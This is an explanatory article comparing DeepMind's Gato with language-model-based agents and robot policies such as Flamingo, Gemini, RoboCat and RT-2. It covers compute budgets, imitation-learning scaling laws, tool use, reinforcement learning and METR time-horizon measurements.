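Flamingo learned to predict the text that accompanied images and videos on the web. As with GPT-3, a user could then teach it a task in the prompt, by showing it a few photographs with the right answers followed by a new one. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, its accuracy rose from 56.3% with no example images to 67.6% with 32. The best system fine-tuned for that test scored 80.2%, after training on 444,000 examples. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, Flamingo scored 57.8%,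 compared with 54.4% for the best fine-tuned system. It beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks, using about a thousandth of their task-specific data.

Flamingo's in-context learning was much better than Gato's, but Flamingo couldn't act because it produced only text. Its training included no games or robots, and it would have been far too slow to control Gato's robot arm. The two models can't be compared directly even on images, because DeepMind published no scores for Gato's captions.

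### Train from scratch or reuse?

Oriol Vinyals, who worked on both models, described the choice on the Lex Fridman Podcast as a question for the whole field: "should we train from scratch or should we embrace modularity?" He used "modularity" to mean building new systems out of networks that already work, much as programmers build on existing software libraries, and he thought the idea would last.

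Alayrac and colleagues had tested it on a small scale. They used the smallest Flamingo, whose language model has 1.4 billion parameters, close to Gato's size. They expressed its scores on five benchmarks as percentages of the best published results and averaged them:

| Language model inside Flamingo | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained and frozen | 70.7 |
| Pretrained, then trained further with the rest | 62.7 |
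| Started from random weights | 57.8 |

The middle row shows that starting from a good language model isn't enough. When training could change the weights, the model apparently lost some of what it had learned from text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Alayrac and colleagues found that freezing the weights also worked better than mixing the original text back into the training data. Gato was trained on a similar mixture that also included actions.

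The 13-point gap between the top and bottom rows slightly overstates the value of reuse, because the network that started from random weights also had less training data, having never seen Chinchilla's text. The choice of data mattered more than the starting point. When Alayrac and colleagues kept the frozen language model but left out the illustrated web pages, the score fell by about 17 points.

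Reusing a trained model also saves money. DeepMind had already paid to train Chinchilla, so the Flamingo team got that model's knowledge of language for free. Gato's weights were harder to build on. Vinyals said it was extraordinarily hard to expand a trained network of a billion parameters into a larger one without starting again. Flamingo's modular design had a similar problem, because nobody knew how to move its added parts to a newer language model.

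### The difference in budget

Chinchilla came out of a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

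The usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token gives, for Chinchilla,

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Training DeepMind's language model Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly 160 times the 3.7 × 10²¹ used for Gato. Chinchilla also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, about 40 times Gato's 35 billion.

| | Gato | Chinchilla | Ratio |
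|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.18 billion | 70 billion | 59 |
| All training tokens | 524 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 |
| Plain-text tokens | 35 billion | 1.4 trillion | 40 |
| Operations | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 160 |

These figures don't include the computation used to add vision to Chinchilla, so Flamingo's total was even larger. A model trained with 160 times the computation should do better whatever its method, and nobody has published a Gato-style model at frontier scale that would show what the method could do with as much computation.

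Researchers have proposed or implied at least five explanations for why frontier AI grew out of language-model pretraining. Smaller experiments have tested parts of the explanations based on data, what text teaches, and instructions. The explanations based on Gato's size limit and on money are mostly hindsight.

### Text is plentiful and recorded actions are not

People write for their own reasons and post the text on the web. Almost nobody records their keystrokes or hand movements along with what they were looking at, so Reed and colleagues had no web-scale dataset for control.

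Gato's problem, however, was that its control data was very repetitive, not that there was too little of it. DeepMind's control recordings came to about 1.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than all the text Chinchilla trained on, though Gato saw only about 450 billion control tokens during training. Around 70% of the tokens in the recordings came from simple simulated bodies with randomly altered proportions, and less than 0.1% came from a real robot. A trillion tokens of these simulated bodies mostly cover walking, while the same amount of web text covers subjects as different as law, cooking and car repair.

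Reed and colleagues suggested several sources of data. Researchers were releasing more datasets for offline reinforcement learning, many people were already playing online games, and developers of self-driving cars were recording human drivers. Online video was the most promising source because there was so much of it, but a video of someone playing a game doesn't include the buttons they pressed.

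OpenAI found a way around this in 2022 with an agent for the building game Minecraft. As *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains, the team first used a small set of recordings with known actions to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video. They used this model to label a much larger collection of online video, then trained the agent to imitate the labeled actions. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the model can use the frames that come after it. For example, if the view swings left, the player probably moved the mouse left.

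Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *NitroGen*, automatically extracting players' actions from 40,000 hours of public gameplay video covering more than 1,000 games. Using video as a remedy therefore worked, at least for games, though it took about four years to reach this scale.

Robots have no equivalent, since few people post videos of themselves operating a robot arm. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released what they describe as the largest open dataset of people controlling robots remotely. It contains about 3,500 hours and covers 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. Someone reading aloud at 150 words a minute would need more than 100 million hours to get through Chinchilla's training text. The comparison is rough, since an hour of speech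 isn't equivalent to an hour of robot control, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

The main objection is that more recordings might not have been enough. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers trained driving policies on increasing numbers of simulated traffic scenes. The policy trained by imitation improved at first but began to level off at about 20,000 scenes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on no more than 10,000 scenes collided much less often and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. In driving, at least, the training method seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

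### How imitation improves with scale

When DeepMind published Gato, nobody had scaling laws for behaviour cloning comparable to those for language. Researchers have since measured some. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, an early example, covered Atari and the dungeon game NetHack and reported power laws for both the imitator's loss and its game score.

At Microsoft, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) studied larger transformers in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, using 8.6 years of recorded human play from the multiplayer game Bleeding Edge. One of their designs closely resembled Gato. It split each screen into 540 tokens and each action into 16, and only the action tokens counted towards the loss. The network therefore got a training signal from 16 of every 556 tokens, or about 3%, as in Gato's robot data.

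In that design, the best way to spend a larger budget was mostly on data. For a budget of C operations, the best model size N and number of tokens D grew as

N ∝ C^0.32 and D ∝ C^0.68.

For a Gato-like design, ten times the computation calls for a network about twice as large and nearly five times as much data. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues had found that network size and data should each grow about threefold. The Gato-like design's greater need for data made the shortage of recorded actions worse.

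Pearce and colleagues identified two causes. The training signal is sparse, and an action reveals little about the situation. For example, a player may keep walking straight ahead to chase an enemy, to escape from one or to get somewhere. They reproduced the effect with a small language model trained on Shakespeare. When they scored it on only one character in 16, and had it predict only which of two arbitrary groups that character belonged to, the exponent for model size fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

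The problem therefore comes partly from design, and some of it can be fixed. Pearce and colleagues tried a second network that represented each screen as a single vector, much as JAT does. With ten times the computation, the best size for this network was three to five times larger, depending on how they fitted the curve. Another remedy is to train the network to predict future images as well as actions, which gives it far more to learn from in each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) applies this to driving and examines how it changes the benefit of additional data. Gato's results may therefore understate what imitation from scratch could do.

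In January 2026, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, came about as close as anyone has to repeating Gato's approach in the open. They trained networks from scratch to imitate people playing 3D video games, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. For the largest, the loss followed

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^0.23,

where D is the number of recorded frames, L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of data would remove, and D_c is a constant. Doubling the data removes about 15% of the loss above L∞. Halving it takes about 19 times as much data. Yue and colleagues used about 7,000 hours of play for these measurements, so the next halving would take roughly 135,000 hours. This is predictable progress, but expensive if people have to play every hour of it.

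They also found that larger networks trained on more data relied more on the screen, a benefit that the loss alone doesn't capture. Networks trained by imitation often learn to repeat their previous action instead of using what is on the screen, because people usually hold a key down for many frames. Play improved less evenly. In a simple shooting game, the four networks scored 24, 21, 28 and 37, from smallest to largest, and in a hovercraft race the smallest was faster than the second largest.

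### What predicting text teaches

Text describes goals, causes and plans in every field that people write about, so knowledge gained from one document is often useful for another. A network that predicts the next word of a recipe has to learn something about the order in which people cook things, and one that predicts the end of a detective story does better if it keeps track of who knows what. A network trained on Breakout recordings mainly learns where to move a paddle, which is less useful for other tasks.

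A text token can convey much more information than an Atari action. Atari has at most 18 possible actions, so each carries no more than log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. Gato's text tokens come from a vocabulary of 32,000, so each can carry up to log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. The real amounts are lower for both because much text and play is predictable.

Gato provides some of the evidence against this explanation, since pretraining on text and images alone helped with only one of the four held-out control tasks. But DeepMind ran that test on a smaller network, which may have been too small for pretraining on text to help much with other tasks. Reed and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result from the same year, in which a control system built around a pretrained language model did better on new household and BabyAI tasks.

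Later work on robots gives this explanation qualified support. Many robot policies now start from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), performance dropped by more than 20% on every benchmark when researchers trained the policy from scratch instead. *VLM4VLA* (2026) also found a consistent benefit, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot. Knowledge from text and images also doesn't replace training on robot actions. One model in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) succeeded in 13% of attempts when it started from a general vision-language model, and in 40% when it had also been pretrained on robot actions from 100 tasks.

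Comparisons like these are usually unequal, because the policy trained from scratch doesn't get extra computation to match what was used to pretrain the language model. That is reasonable for someone who can download a language model for free, but it doesn't show which method would win with equal total computation. Allshire and colleagues found that a policy without a large language model made better use of the computation spent on robot training. The policy with one overtook it only at the largest number of examples per training step they tried. The policy without one still used smaller pretrained networks to process images and instructions, so it wasn't trained entirely from scratch.

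Allshire and colleagues also found that freezing the vision-language model worked badly for robots, whereas freezing the language model had worked best in Flamingo. Captions are made of words, which Flamingo's language model, Chinchilla, could already produce. Joint movements are less like anything in Chinchilla's training, so training a robot policy probably requires changing the language model more and risking some forgetting.

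### Giving instructions in words

Gato needed fine-tuning for any task it hadn't already learned, so it was mainly useful for the tasks in its training data. By contrast, a user could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it, which made language models useful for many jobs their developers had never thought of.

Yue and colleagues tested how text instructions affect networks trained to imitate recorded play. In a maze in the shooting game Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, the networks consistently failed to press all three. Pressing a button takes up very little of a recording, so a network can imitate the rest of the play well and still miss it. When they added the text "press the red button", success rates rose substantially. They ran each network only five times with the instruction and five times without, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

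Yue and colleagues trained the Quake policy from scratch, so a network doesn't need to begin as a language model to follow instructions. Gato could also follow simple instructions in BabyAI. But the training instructions in the Quake experiment came from a commercial vision-language model, which inferred the player's goals from the recordings, so the policy could learn from text partly because another network had already learned language.

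Some skills are also hard to describe in words. A written instruction can specify which block a robot should pick up, but not exactly how hard to grip it or how to correct a slip. For such skills, a demonstration may still be the better way to convey the task.

### The limit set by the robot arm

Language models did not have to meet the 50-millisecond deadline that kept Gato small, because a chatbot is still usable if it takes a second to start its answer.

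The effect shows up in Gato's 444 training tokens per parameter, far above the 20 or so that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule suggests for a language model. If one spent Gato's budget according to their rule, the number of parameters N would satisfy

6 × N × 20N = 3.7 × 10²¹,

which gives N ≈ 5.6 billion, nearly five times Gato's size, trained on about 110 billion tokens.

DeepMind's choice may still have been reasonable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. If a network has to act every 50 milliseconds, it may be worth making it smaller and training it for longer. The rule also may not apply to imitation. Pearce and colleagues found that, with a training budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the best size for their Gato-like imitator was about 11 million parameters, compared with 110 million for a network that used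 the same tokens to predict images. Their budgets were far too small for a reliable estimate at Gato's scale, but the result suggests that the size limit hurt Gato's performance less than a comparison with language models implies.

Real-time control still limits model size. Yue and colleagues wanted their game-playing networks to run at 20 actions per second on a gaming PC, so they trained small networks from scratch instead of adapting a large vision-language model. But this limit is a weak explanation for why the whole field went another way, because it didn't stop anyone from training a much larger Gato for games and simulations.

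### Money and users

Companies could sell the text that language models produced. OpenAI had offered paid access to GPT-3 since 2020, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sales help pay for the next model, and developers learn what to improve from users' ratings and complaints. Gato had no sales or user feedback because Reed and colleagues did not deploy it to users. It is also hard to see who would have paid for it in 2022, when specialist agents were better at most of its tasks.

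There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Pearce and colleagues remark that scaling became a high-priority research topic for language models as people understood their value in the real world, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. The timing also fits poorly. Before ChatGPT existed, DeepMind had already used 160 times as much computation for Chinchilla, a research model rather than a product, as for Gato. Revenue probably explains much of the growth in language-model budgets after 2022, but DeepMind was prioritizing language models before that revenue arrived.

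## How did language models come to see, use tools and act?

Developers turned language models into agents by training them on images and sound as well as text, connecting them to programs that carry out written commands, and then rewarding them for completing tasks correctly. These agents have a lot in common with Gato, but their developers worked in a different order and used different data.

### Images from the start

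Flamingo's designers had added vision to a finished, frozen language model. Google instead trained its Gemini models on text, images, audio and video together. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), calls them "multimodal from the beginning". Their input is a single sequence that can mix text, images, audio and video frames in any order.

Gemini is closer to Gato than to Flamingo in both its joint training and its output. Flamingo could only write text, while Gemini can also produce images as discrete tokens in the same sequence. This goes further than Gato, which took in images but never learned to predict them.

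Gemini's method of encoding images also draws on Flamingo's, and it receives sound as features from an existing speech model, so not all of the system was trained from scratch. The Gemini report lists web documents, books, code and media as training data and does not mention robot or game recordings. Its introduction cites Gato, but for image understanding rather than control.

The Gemini Team asked whether a jointly trained model can match models built for a single domain, a question Gato's poor Atari scores had also raised. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, set new records on 10 of 12 text and reasoning benchmarks and on all 20 image, video and speech benchmarks. A large enough network can evidently do well at all of these at once. But showing that learning from pictures improved its writing would require comparing it with a network of the same size trained only on text.

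The team did run a comparison of that kind at the fine-tuning stage. It trained one copy of the mid-sized Gemini Pro on text alone and another on text and images, then had raters compare their answers to text-only questions. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the difference was 0.01, with a margin of 0.01. Adding images therefore neither harmed nor noticeably improved the text answers. The team says it had to balance the two kinds of data carefully.

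### One turn of the tool loop

A language model that produces only text can't act unless another program carries out what it writes. Suppose a user asks how many yen 340 Swiss francs are worth.

1. The developer's software puts a description of each available tool into the input. One entry explains in English that `exchange_rate` takes two currency codes and returns today's rate.
2. The model reads the question and writes a structured call, `exchange_rate(from="CHF", to="JPY")`.
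3. A program outside the model recognizes the call, pauses the model and looks up the rate, which is, say, 180.
4. The program adds "180" to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It may make another call, perhaps to a calculator, or answer that the francs are worth 61,200 yen.

Gemini writes its calls as blocks of code, so a single block can combine several tools. The Gemini Team fine-tuned an early version of Gemini Pro to use programming and search, and compared it with the same model without that training:

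| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Questions about recent news (Realtime QA) | 39.2% | 70.8% |

The largest gain was on recent news, which makes sense because a model can't have learned about events after its training. Some of the gain in mathematics may have come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the tools.

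### From ReAct to computer use

An influential early version of this loop appeared five months after Gato. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions, such as searching Wikipedia. They also tested it in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation with chores such as putting a clean plate in the fridge. With one or two examples in the prompt, the model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of an agent trained by imitation. Gato had failed to show this kind of quick adaptation, although a text-only simulation suits a language model.

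Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) worked on when to use a tool. In *Toolformer*, a language model inserted possible calls into ordinary documents, and software ran each one. They kept a call only if its result made the next words easier to predict:

(loss without the result) − (loss with the result) ≥ τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932, 94 years ago", for example, a calculator's answer of 94 helps to predict the second number. They then fine-tuned the model on the documents with the useful calls left in, so they needed only a handful of human examples for each tool.

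In June 2023 OpenAI made tool calls a standard feature called function calling. Developers describe their functions to the model, which has learned to reply with a call in a fixed format when using a function would help.

Anthropic extended the idea to whole computers in October 2024. Its Claude model received a screenshot and wrote a command, such as clicking a certain point or typing a word. A program carried out the command and returned a new screenshot. This is probably the closest language models have come to how Gato played Atari, with pixels as input and a small set of actions as output. But a mouse and keyboard work with almost any software, so the model doesn't need a new set of actions for each task.

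### Actions with names

Gato runs in the same basic loop as a language model that uses tools. Oriol Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that an agent is a model that can take actions in an environment, which may then return a new observation for it to act on. By that definition, a language model in a tool loop is an agent, but Flamingo was not.

The main difference between Gato and a language model that uses tools is how each learns what an action does. Gato could learn what an action token did in a game only from recordings of that game, and this didn't help it work out what the token did in a new game. A tool call uses ordinary words, and the model is given a description of the tool, so it can often use a tool that didn't exist when it was trained.

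Vinyals suggested that Gato's action could simply be the word "up", which would have had a similar advantage. He thought it might also make it easier "to teach the model to correct its own actions". In a tool loop, for example, if the model writes a currency code that doesn't exist, the program can return an error message in English, and the model can read it and try again.

Reed and colleagues hoped that language would connect dissimilar agents, and for software they seem to have been right. A calendar, a search engine and a database are very different environments, but a model can operate all of them through text.

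Writing actions as words can be slow, though. A tool call may take a dozen tokens or more, and the network normally produces them one at a time. Gato needed only one token to press a button and five to move its robot arm. The extra time matters little for a web search, but it matters a lot for an arm that needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

### Learning from checked answers

A model trained only to predict text learns to write as people write, so, like other imitators, it is largely limited to the skill of those it imitates. One way past this limit is to train the model on people's judgments of answers. The Gemini Team had raters compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The team notes that for many skills, choosing the better answer is easier than demonstrating an ideal one. A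 model can therefore learn to write better answers than its raters could, as long as they can recognize them.

For some tasks, a program can do the judging. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. In a simple version of the method, the loss for one attempt is

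Loss = −(r − r̄) · Σₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens the model wrote, and r̄ is the average reward for all its attempts at that problem. If two out of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25. The successful attempts then get a weight of 0.75, which makes them more likely in future, and the failed ones get −0.25, which makes them less likely.

Apart from that weight, this is the same formula as Gato's loss, but the tokens come from the model's own attempts instead of an expert's recordings. If the model finds a better solution than any in its training data, training will make that solution more likely.

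Learning from rewards only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Pretraining makes the model good enough that some of its attempts are right.

Demis Hassabis made a broader version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He thought that by far the quickest route to AGI was to start with what people already know, though he said an AI could in theory learn everything from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He expected large multimodal models to be part of the final system, with planning and search added on top.

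In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, sometimes hundreds. Under these conditions, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

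That would still be very useful, but models have since gone beyond what they could have copied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics, for which there were no existing solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning is probably not the whole reason, since the models had also improved in other ways.

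Reed and colleagues trained Gato purely by imitation "for simplicity", but saw no reason in principle why it couldn't also learn by reinforcement, either from recordings or by acting. Gato imitated specialists that had already learned by trial and error. Language models imitate people first and then learn by trial and error, so they are no longer limited by the skill of the people they imitate.

Many tasks have no automatic check, which limits the method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. Skills may carry over to some extent. Hassabis said in 2024 that getting better at coding could improve a model's general reasoning, although he wanted to see much more evidence of this.

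### What general agents could do by late 2026

The strongest public models in early December 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three worked as agents, and much of their progress was in finishing longer tasks.

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI, measures this with a "time horizon". It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, of the form

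P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, this measures the difficulty of a task and not how long the model works on it. The models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

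In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

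The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A model's success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

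Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more checkable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

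A gap that large is a reason for caution in using METR's chart to predict when AI will do a whole job. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart's extrapolated trend, so the gap was widening.

Tasks that depend on judgment remained harder. In one test that Newsroom America describes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

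### Is a frontier model a single policy?

A model like Claude Fable 5.2 uses a single set of weights to write software, read charts and operate a computer, so a reader could fairly ask how it differs from a scaled-up Gato.

In the ordinary technical sense, such a model is a single policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that one policy can serve many tasks if it takes the goal as an input:

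π(action | observations, goal).

A language model takes its goal from the user's request. DeepMind was therefore right that one network could act in many different domains, and today's language models are much stronger evidence for this than Gato was. But the developers of these models didn't follow the single-policy path, because they trained them first on text and other media rather than on recorded behaviour.

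| | Gato | Frontier language models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Reinforcement learning in separate specialists, then imitation in one network | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning in the same network |
| Main data | Recorded actions in games, simulators and robots | Text, code and other media, then the model's own attempts at tasks |
| Role of language | One kind of output among many | The usual form of instructions, reasoning and actions |
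| Outside programs | Translate observations and actions | Also search, calculate and run code |

Language models are also trained on some data like Gato's. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune them on examples of good behaviour, including tool use. The Gemini Team used examples written by people or generated by models. This is behaviour cloning, the method DeepMind used for Gato, but it is now a fairly short stage in the middle of training instead of the foundation.

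Outside programs make it harder to say what the "one policy" is. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and manages the loop, and chooses the scaffold after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. METR's time horizons therefore measure the model and scaffold together. *Gemini* describes a stronger example, AlphaCode 2, which combined a Gemini model with search and tools. It ranked in the top 15% of entrants on a competitive programming site, up from the top half for its predecessor. Gato also needed outside code, but that code didn't solve any part of the task.

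The number of AI products is a poor guide to the number of networks behind them. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 as a system that sent each request to one of several models. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which have different safeguards and rules about who can use them.

Language models resemble Gato most in computer use, where one network takes an image of the screen as input and outputs what to press. The resemblance is weakest for actions that have to be fast and have no useful names, such as setting the torques at a robot's joints.

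## Do today's robots run on a policy like Gato?

Today's robots use part of Gato's approach. The leading robot policies still learn mostly by imitating recorded actions, and one network can often control several kinds of robot. But since 2023 most have started from a vision-language model, and hardly any train on games. In autumn 2026 general-purpose language models also began to beat dedicated robot policies on some tests, though they were slow and expensive.

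### RoboCat, Gato's direct descendant

In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) kept Gato's 1.18-billion-parameter transformer and its way of turning joint readings and actions into tokens. They dropped text, conversation and game-playing, and trained the network on 240 tasks for real and simulated robot arms. They used Atari only as a source of pictures for training the image encoder.

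That part was new. Gato turned each image patch into a vector, which the transformer could read but not predict. In RoboCat, a separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, divides each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and matches every cell to the nearest entry in a learned list. The entry's number becomes the token. Because images are now integers like everything else, the transformer can learn to predict them too:

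Loss = −Σ log p(action tokens) − Σ log p(image tokens five steps later).

Bousmalis and colleagues trained their model to predict the frame five steps ahead because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Adding this prediction to the training objective improved performance, much as predicting observations did for JAT.

RoboCat is given its task as a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. The team could therefore train it on failed attempts too. If an arm drops the apple beside the bowl, the episode still shows how to reach the scene in its last frame, so that frame can be used as the goal. The drawback is that the goal picture is repeated at every timestep, so RoboCat's window of 1,024 tokens holds only about three steps, half as many as Gato's.

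To add a task, the team went through a cycle:

1. People operate the arm by remote control to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations.
2. The team fine-tunes a copy of RoboCat on them.
3. The copy practises on real robots by itself, while another network judges from the camera images whether each attempt succeeded.
4. The team adds the demonstrations and the new attempts to the old data and trains the next RoboCat on everything.

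A person normally has to reset the table between a robot's attempts. Bousmalis and colleagues avoided much of this work by pairing opposite tasks. For example, a policy that takes gears off pegs prepares the table for one that puts them on. They demonstrated one full cycle.

The final version's results on real arms varied widely:

| Task | Arm | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack red on blue | Sawyer | Main training | 80% |
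| Stack blue on green | Sawyer | Main training | 45% |
| Build a tower | Sawyer | Main training | 23% |
| Put gears on pegs | Panda | Main training | 77% |
| Put fruit in a bowl | Panda | Fine-tuning on 500 / 1,000 demonstrations | 84% / 84% |
| Fit shapes into matching holes | Panda | Fine-tuning on 500 / 1,000 demonstrations | 6% / 13% |
| Lift a gear | KUKA | Fine-tuning on 500 / 1,000 demonstrations | 56% / 86% |

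The KUKA result is the most striking, because RoboCat had never controlled that arm before. The arm has a three-fingered hand and needs 14 numbers per action, twice as many as any arm in the main training. Fine-tuning was essential, though. A version of RoboCat trained on fewer tasks never succeeded with the KUKA arm until the team fine-tuned it.

On the blocks that Gato had stacked, RoboCat averaged 80% success and Gato 78%, so focusing on robots brought no clear gain in a familiar task. But it seems to have helped with a new task, stacking blue on green. Gato reached 60% after 500 demonstrations, while a limited version of RoboCat, trained only on stacking and building, reached 82% after 100 and 88% after 500. This fits DeepMind's earlier finding that Gato's unrelated tasks made it harder to learn new stacking tasks. The two agents also encode images differently and learn to predict different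 things, so the choice of data may not fully explain the improvement.

### RT-2 and actions written as text

A month after RoboCat, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite approach. It started with large models that could already answer questions about pictures, then trained them to answer what action a robot should take to do a task, such as picking up an apple. The paper called the result a vision-language-action model.

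The answer is a string of eight integers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first controls whether the episode ends, the next three move the gripper, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Each integer except the first identifies one of 256 equal bins, so the encoding is close to Gato's. When the question asks for a robot action, the software allows the model to output only valid action tokens.

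One of the underlying models already had a token for each of these numbers. In the other, Brohan and colleagues overwrote the 256 least-used tokens to represent them. Both versions averaged 62% on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. Prior training on numerals therefore probably contributed little, and the benefit came from the models' ability to interpret the picture and the instruction.

To test how much the earlier training mattered, the team compared three ways of training the same design. These are average success rates in unfamiliar conditions:

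| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on robot data | 9% | Not tested |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

The drop to 9% when training from scratch partly reflects the size of the network. RT-1, an earlier policy with 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining, averaged 32% after learning from the same robot data. A network with 5 billion parameters was too large to train well from scratch on recordings of 13 robots in an office kitchen. It is fairer to compare RT-1 with the best pretrained models, and the gap is still large, at 32% to 62%.

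Keeping web data in the mixture made almost no difference to the smaller model but added 11 points to the larger one. Brohan and colleagues think the web data stopped the model from forgetting what it had learned before.

Pretraining on web data helped RT-2 understand requests that its robot data had never included, such as moving a drink can next to a picture of Taylor Swift. On tests of this kind, the largest RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. On tasks from the training data, however, RT-2 was no better than RT-1 (91% against 92%). It also learned no new movements from the web data, and did poorly at folding a towel, wiping with one, or picking up an object by its handle.

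Speed was another problem. The largest version ran on a cluster of Google's chips and sent one to three commands a second over the network, while Gato's arm had needed 20 a second.

### Does data from elsewhere help a robot?

Brohan and colleagues built one version of RT-2 on PaLM-E, a Google model from March 2023 that takes in camera images and writes plans in words for other programs to carry out. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) found much clearer transfer from language and images than DeepMind found with Gato. When they had few examples of a simulated planning task, training on the full mixture of robot, language and image data more than doubled the success rate.

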